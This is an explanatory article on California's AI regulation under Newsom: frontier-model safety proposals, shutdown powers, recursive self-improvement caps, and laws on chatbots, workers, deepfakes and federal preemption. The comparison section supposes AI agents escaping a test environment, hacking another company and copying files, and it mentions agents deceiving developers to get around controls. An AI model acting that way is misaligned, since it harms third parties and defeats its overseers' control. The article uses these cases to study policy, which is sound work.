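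Independence is difficult for evaluators because they currently audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, as CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) explained. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they keep getting work. The report suggests that lawmakers consider having state officials assign evaluators to companies. That would remove much of the pressure, though it would not create more qualified evaluators.

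Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the deadline for most would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers dropped from SB 53 in 2025.

Developers of large models would have to show that they can shut the models down in an emergency, under containment plans that an outsider has verified. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown.

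The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Disclosure would give officials data before they set a limit.

The effect of a cap would depend largely on how lawmakers define what it covers. If it applied only when no human took part, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. Lost Coast Outpost described the power more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI. Under that wording, the state might be able to restrict ordinary coding assistants, because AI engineers use them to build models.

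The report also proposes a way to pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 planned but did not fund. AI companies would pay a surcharge on top of their auditors' fees.

### SB 1047 and the new proposal compared

Suppose a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has spent $400 million on computing to train a model. It tests the model's hacking skills in a closed environment. Agents running on the model escape, break into another company's computers and copy some files. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

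Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general by nine on Thursday if the escape had clearly raised the risk of critical harm. That would have been easy to argue when agents were attacking real systems unprompted. If the developer had also broken the law, for instance by never building a shutdown capability, and that violation had led to the damage, the penalty could have reached $40 million, a tenth of the computing cost.

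Under SB 53, the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to the state. Loss of control counts only when someone is injured or killed, and copying a few files causes far less than $1 billion in damage. The developer might still have to report the escape if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raised catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. If the developer had failed to follow its own framework, it would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

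If lawmakers add loss-of-control incidents to the definition, as Newsom's order suggested, the November proposal would require the developer to report by nine on Wednesday. An outside organisation would already be checking the developer's tests. If the agents were still active and the developer did nothing, the state could order it to shut the model down.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 proposal |
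|---|---|---|---|
| Report of this escape | Within 72 hours | Probably none | Within 48 hours |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | Yes, with outside verification |
| Who could force a shutdown | A court, at the attorney general's request | No specific power | State officials, if the developer refuses to act |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Throughout training, development and deployment |
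| Limits on recursive self-improvement | None | None | State may set a cap |

Newsom's 2026 proposal brings back the shutdown capability and outside audits of SB 1047, along with a reporting deadline measured in days. It goes further by letting officials order a shutdown, licensing auditors and limiting recursive self-improvement. Newsom did not specifically object to audits or a shutdown capability in his veto letter, so reviving them does not contradict it. But his veto blocked them for two years, and he signed SB 53 without either.

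### A brake instead of a switch

In September, Newsom promised to advance an "AI kill switch". On 1 December he made an unannounced appearance at a Politico event in San Francisco and said of the switch, "No one can find it." He added that some people doubted it existed and that his administration had wanted to "stress test" the idea. McCormick (2026), in *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*, quoted him as now wanting "an emergency brake that can throttle and then ultimately can slow down".

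He overstated the problem in one respect, because a company can stop a model that runs only on its own computers by turning them off or cutting off access. Stopping a model is harder if an agent has set up programs on someone else's machines, and nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded or stolen. A sudden stop can also cause harm if hospitals or businesses depend on the model. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, had warned in September that a kill switch might not be technically feasible.

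A brake with several stages deals with the problem of sudden stops. A developer could first slow the agents down, then cut off their internet access, then suspend them, and shut down the whole model only if these steps failed. Newsweek described the November proposal similarly, as a system with several layers of intervention. But none of these stages can stop a copy of the model outside the developer's control. SB 1047's shutdown rule had the same gap, and security against theft does more to close it than any brake.

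### Support and objections

Newsom's office collected praise for the report in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's staff chose the comments, but some are specific enough to be useful. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI had expected the kill-switch section to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice in it on how emergency powers should work. He also noticed that the report left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the verification organisations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation to count a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. That would cover well-funded laboratories with powerful models but few customers, which SB 53 largely exempts.

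Anthropic was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Cuéllar, who had since become the company's chief global affairs officer, spoke for it on the subject.

An emergency shutdown order raises a question of due process because it would take effect before a judge had heard from the company. A later ruling could not undo the losses of customers who had relied on the model. Supporters can argue that health inspectors close dangerous restaurants on the same principle, and that AI agents may do damage faster than a court can schedule a hearing. The power would also apply only after a company had refused to act. The objection is a poor reason to drop the power, but lawmakers would need to set a high standard of proof, a short time limit for each order and a right to a prompt hearing.

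Industry would pay for the evaluators and the CalCompute surcharge, and would bear any delay to its products. Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, said that California did not have to choose between safety and innovation. Newsom argued on 1 December that regulation "creates trust", and he dismissed the claim that rules would let China win the AI race. He said he believed in "rules for risk-taking, not recklessness", almost the same phrase he had used in September 2024 when explaining his doubts about SB 1047.

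Even with these replies, it is unclear how much the rules would cost or who would pay. An evaluator's fees are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a start-up could find even modest testing expensive, and Newsom's office said the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". SB 53 exempts small firms from most of its duties, and the cost of the new rules will depend largely on whether lawmakers do the same.

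Newsom's ambitions also invite suspicion, and they may well explain the tone of his announcements. But they are a poor explanation for the substance of his proposal, which follows closely from gaps that the summer's incidents had exposed, and the next governor has endorsed most of it. Many people expect Newsom to run for president. He promoted the report on a visit to Washington as a model for state legislation, while his press releases attacked Trump for doing nothing. He made the proposal with about two months left in office, so a successor would have to get it through the Legislature and answer for how the powers worked.

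### What passes to Becerra

On 1 December Newsom promised another executive order for the following week. It would direct agencies to begin their administrative work early so they would be ready when new AI laws passed. McCormick still described the order as a plan on 7 December. The order cannot create the shutdown power or the cap, which need legislation.

Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) identified two senators with relevant proposals. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney wants state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving the state Senate for Congress.

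Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the bills in a special session so they could take effect immediately. A new Legislature takes office on 7 December, so that decision will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who takes over in January. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not include a cap on recursive self-improvement, and he said only that he would go further where the evidence warranted it.

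## What has Newsom decided on children, workers, elections, privacy and federal control?

Most of the AI bills that reached Newsom dealt with harms people were already reporting rather than catastrophic risk. These harms ranged from chatbots that discussed suicide with teenagers to software that helped managers fire workers. That made it harder for him to ask for more evidence, as he had with SB 1047, and he mostly objected that lawmakers had written the bills too broadly.

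### Children and companion chatbots

On 13 October 2025, Newsom acted on two bills about companion chatbots, which are AI programs that keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. He signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 243 lets minors use these chatbots but regulates the companies that run them. An operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. People injured by a violation can sue.

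AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Newsom supported the aim but thought the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools, Newsday reported. He also argued that keeping young people from using the tools would not prepare them for a future in which AI is widespread, according to PYMNTS.

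His prediction was plausible. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, and persistent users can often get around its restrictions, so a company would struggle to show that a harmful reply was not foreseeable. Many companies would have found it safer to turn minors away. Critics also told Axios that the bill would have required factually accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). But supporters could accept a temporary ban if companies had to prove that a product was safe for children before selling it to them. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

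Newsom promised a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, and on 10 September 2026 he signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One of them, SB 1119, sets time limits for minors using companion chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans, CalMatters reported. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. The law also requires independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

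SB 1119 is narrower than AB 1064 in that a company can comply by taking the required precautions, without having to show that its chatbot could never foreseeably cause harm. It is much tougher than SB 243, which has no audits or parental alerts. Newsom got a more workable law than the bill he had vetoed, but children had weaker protection for another year.

Newsom was less careful about breadth when he signed AB 1709, another of the 13 bills. It makes social media companies either remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto because it thought the bill defined those features broadly enough to create a full ban on social media for under-16s. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar risk. One difference is that a company can switch off autoplay completely,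 but nobody yet knows how to remove every harmful reply from a chatbot. Newsom said he signed AB 1709 because parents "can't compete" with the companies' engineering and algorithms.

Another of the bills imposes an outright four-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children, a small class of products.

### The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions

Newsom also influenced AI rules that never came to him for signature. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, spent years drafting rules for software that makes decisions about people. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members. In April 2025, Newsom wrote to the board urging it to narrow the draft, warning of unintended consequences and of costs that could threaten California's lead in technology.

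The board narrowed it the following month. Early drafts covered software that played a key part in a human's decision, along with some targeted advertising and the training of certain AI systems. The final rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. From January 2027, businesses that use such software must tell people beforehand, explain how it works on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The agency's staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million.

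Newsom's letter probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Business groups and some legislators had pressed for the same changes, and the board had already told its staff to trim the draft before he wrote. The revised rules cost less largely because they cover fewer decisions. Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. Although the software did most of the sorting, the employer can fall outside the rules if the manager understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to overrule it.

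### Workers

Newsom vetoed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", that October. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI for important decisions about workers. It would also have banned them from using AI to infer workers' protected characteristics or union activity, and required them to give notice and keep records, according to the CHRO Association's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Major California Workplace AI Law*.

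Newsom called the restrictions "overly broad" and objected to burdens on employers "using even the most innocuous tools". He wanted to see how well existing regulations worked before adding a law. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* explained that the state had just finished two relevant sets of rules, one from the privacy agency and one from the Civil Rights Council against discrimination by automated hiring systems. Newsom was reasonable to object to the bill's breadth, since an employer shouldn't need a special notice for every scheduling program. But his appeal to existing rules was weak, because he had helped to narrow the privacy agency's rules six months earlier, and those rules would not bind employers until 2027.

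Unions responded by linking AI to his expected run for president. In February 2026, the California Labor Federation asked the state to restrict managers' reliance on AI predictions, require employers to warn staff before AI-related layoffs, and limit workplace monitoring. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, doubted that union members would "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026).

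Labor had nine AI bills in its final package. By 30 September, the deadline for action, Newsom had signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers, reported Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The laws he signed that day include:

- SB 947, which bars employers from disciplining or firing someone on an AI system's word alone
- SB 951, which requires more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effects on hiring
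- AB 1883, which stops employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems
- AB 1331, which bans workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms
- AB 1979, which keeps licensed health professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions

Newsom signed SB 947, McNerney's second attempt at SB 7. When an employer relies mainly on an automated evaluation, a person must review it and corroborate the decision. Workers have a right to know if AI played a part in their punishment and can ask to see the data behind it, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. This ties disclosure to a decision that has hurt someone, which addresses much of Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected to "overly broad definitions", almost the same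 words Newsom had used against SB 7.

The human review could become a formality if a manager approves each recommendation after a glance. Requiring other evidence to corroborate the recommendation makes that harder, but much will depend on how strictly the state enforces the requirement.

The same day, Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". President Trump had ordered American diplomats to use "super intelligence" instead, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The order gives workers no protection and is mainly a jab at Trump. An order from May 2026 was more relevant to workers because it dealt with preparing them and businesses for disruption by AI.

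AB 1864, another law from that day, requires companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what genetic material they are sending. Someone trying to make a bioweapon may need such a supplier no matter which AI model advised them, so the law guards against one of the catastrophic risks that worried SB 1047's supporters without regulating AI developers.

### The rest of the October 2025 package

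Several other AI bills became law alongside SB 243 in October 2025. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, covers many of them.

| Bill | What it does | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own | 2026 |
| AB 325 | Restricts rival businesses' use of shared pricing algorithms | 2026 |
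| AB 489 | Bars AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals | 2026 |
| AB 621 | Strengthens remedies against people and services behind deepfake pornography | 2026 |
| SB 524 | Requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report | 2026 |
| AB 853 | Requires large platforms to show available data on whether content came from AI | 2027 |
| AB 1043 | Requires operating systems and app stores to pass users' age ranges to apps | 2027 |

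AB 316 could matter most if AI agents cause more damage. A company whose agent breaks into a computer can still argue that it took proper care or that someone else was responsible, but it cannot avoid blame just because nobody told the agent to do it.

### Election deepfakes

Newsom moved fastest on elections, and the courts threw out most of what he signed. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a parody campaign advert on X in which a cloned voice made Kamala Harris appear to mock her own candidacy. Newsom publicly replied that such manipulation should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks. He signed three such bills on 17 September at the Dreamforce conference, where he also expressed concern about SB 1047's chilling effect.

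AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and with malice distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates and elections during set periods around a vote. It allowed parody only with a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content after users reported it. AB 2355 required political committees to disclose AI-made material in their adverts.

Christopher Kohls, who had made the video, sued at once. He argued that the required label would have filled his whole screen. On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839, saying it was a hammer when the state needed a scalpel. In August 2025 Mendez struck down the law under the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including many false statements.

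X and others challenged AB 2655, and Mendez struck it down the same month. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. These rulings did not cover AB 2355, which concerns a committee's own advertising.

Newsom's worry about deceptive videos was fair, because a fake released two days before an election can spread faster than any correction. But the video that prompted his promise was a poor example. Its creator had posted it on his own account with a parody label, and a ban broad enough to cover it would also cover protected satire. Newsom accepted the same kind of breadth here that he criticised in bills regulating companies.

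### Federal preemption

The ruling on AB 2655 was a case of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Republicans in Congress tried to override far more state laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulated AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, which would probably have made SB 53 and SB 243 unenforceable.

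Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. Newsom called the order a con.

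An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The funding threat may work better on states that need the money, though it is also open to challenge.

Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state lines and that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. That is a good argument for one national standard but a poor one for a moratorium, which would remove the state rules without replacing them. Newsom has said he would accept a federal standard at least as protective as California's, and in November 2026 he asked Congress to adopt the state's framework.

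Trump has preferred voluntary promises, and on 29 September 2026 he said leading technology executives had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. Newsom answered the next day that California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership". The November midterms gave Democrats control of Congress, so from January a preemption law would need Democratic votes and Trump's signature. That makes a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them unlikely before 2029. California's AI laws can still be challenged in court, and the deepfake cases show that the state can lose.

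### California's stake in the industry

Newsom's case for restraint starts with a figure he used in 2024, that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. The figure appears to come from Forbes's yearly list of promising private AI companies. Such a list leaves out public companies like Google, Meta and Nvidia, all based in California, so it may understate the state's lead in some respects. The figure also doesn't show whether regulation would make companies leave. The investors, employees and universities they rely on are also in California, and a law that covers anyone selling to Californians would still apply to a company that moved to Texas.

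He has also made technology companies partners in public education. He announced a joint effort to prepare students and workers for AI at Google's San Francisco office in August 2025 (pictured in Newsio's *California just passed new AI and social media laws*, 2025). Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM agreed to provide free training and tools to schools and public colleges. The agreements give students resources the state might not otherwise be able to afford and introduce millions of potential customers to the companies' products. They also mean that Newsom relies on help from companies he regulates.

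The state budget gives him a much larger stake. California taxes profits from selling shares at the same rates as wages, so it collects more when employees and investors sell AI shares that have risen in price. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026), this revenue masks a persistent structural deficit, a gap between spending and income that remains in ordinary years. Yu's *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that state analysts expect Becerra to face a $2 billion deficit, which could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29 if the boom collapses in 2027.

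In May 2026 Newsom proposed cutting spending and saving money in case of an AI downturn, according to LAist's *Newsom’s last budget*. He also opposed a temporary tax on billionaires, which its supporters defended by pointing to the fortunes made from AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he and other opponents argued California already depended too heavily on its wealthiest taxpayers.

In his column *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, Walters (2026) argues that the state's politicians want to get tougher on AI while depending on its stock proceeds, which might also help pay for a presidential run. He cites an NBC poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The budget gives Newsom a reason to protect the AI boom as a whole, but it explains his decisions on individual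 bills less well. A rule about firing workers is unlikely to affect Nvidia's share price, and he signed his toughest laws in a year when the state was relying heavily on AI revenue.

### Is there a pattern in the vetoes?

Newsom usually vetoes bills because he thinks they are bad policy, redundant or too expensive for the state, but he also blocks bills that powerful interests oppose, as CalMatters noted in 2025. In each of his best-known AI vetoes, he objected mainly to the bill's scope rather than its cost to the state, and he signed a related bill about a year later.

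| Vetoed | Main objection | Signed later | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Strict rules for large models, whatever their use | SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure replaced most safety duties |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Might ban minors' use of chatbots | SB 1119 (2026) | Required precautions replaced the near-ban |
| SB 7 (2025) | Burdened employers using harmless tools | SB 947 (2026) | Focused on discipline and firing |

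His veto rate is less revealing. MultiState counted eight AI bills signed and three vetoed in 2025, a veto rate of 27 percent. He vetoed 123 of the 917 bills he received that year, or 13 percent, according to the Mountain View Voice. But even if he had been vetoing AI bills at that overall rate, there was about a one in six chance of three or more vetoes out of 11.

Newsom describes his approach as balance, keeping California's lead in technology while dealing with the dangers. The later bills support that description, since they addressed real problems in the earlier ones. Critics think he defers to industry. "His favorite word is 'innovation'", Gonzalez told the Los Angeles Times in 2024. They can point out that companies gained a year each time, and that he was more willing to accept broad bills when unions or worried parents were pressing him and a presidential election was closer.

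The charge that Newsom simply defers to industry fits 2025 better than 2026. It does not fit 2026 because he signed SB 947 that year over the Chamber of Commerce's objections. The critics' best evidence is the 2025 privacy letter. He chose to step in, with no deadline to meet and no flawed bill to sign or reject. He warned of the cost to the technology industry, and he did not come back a year later with the protections the board had dropped.
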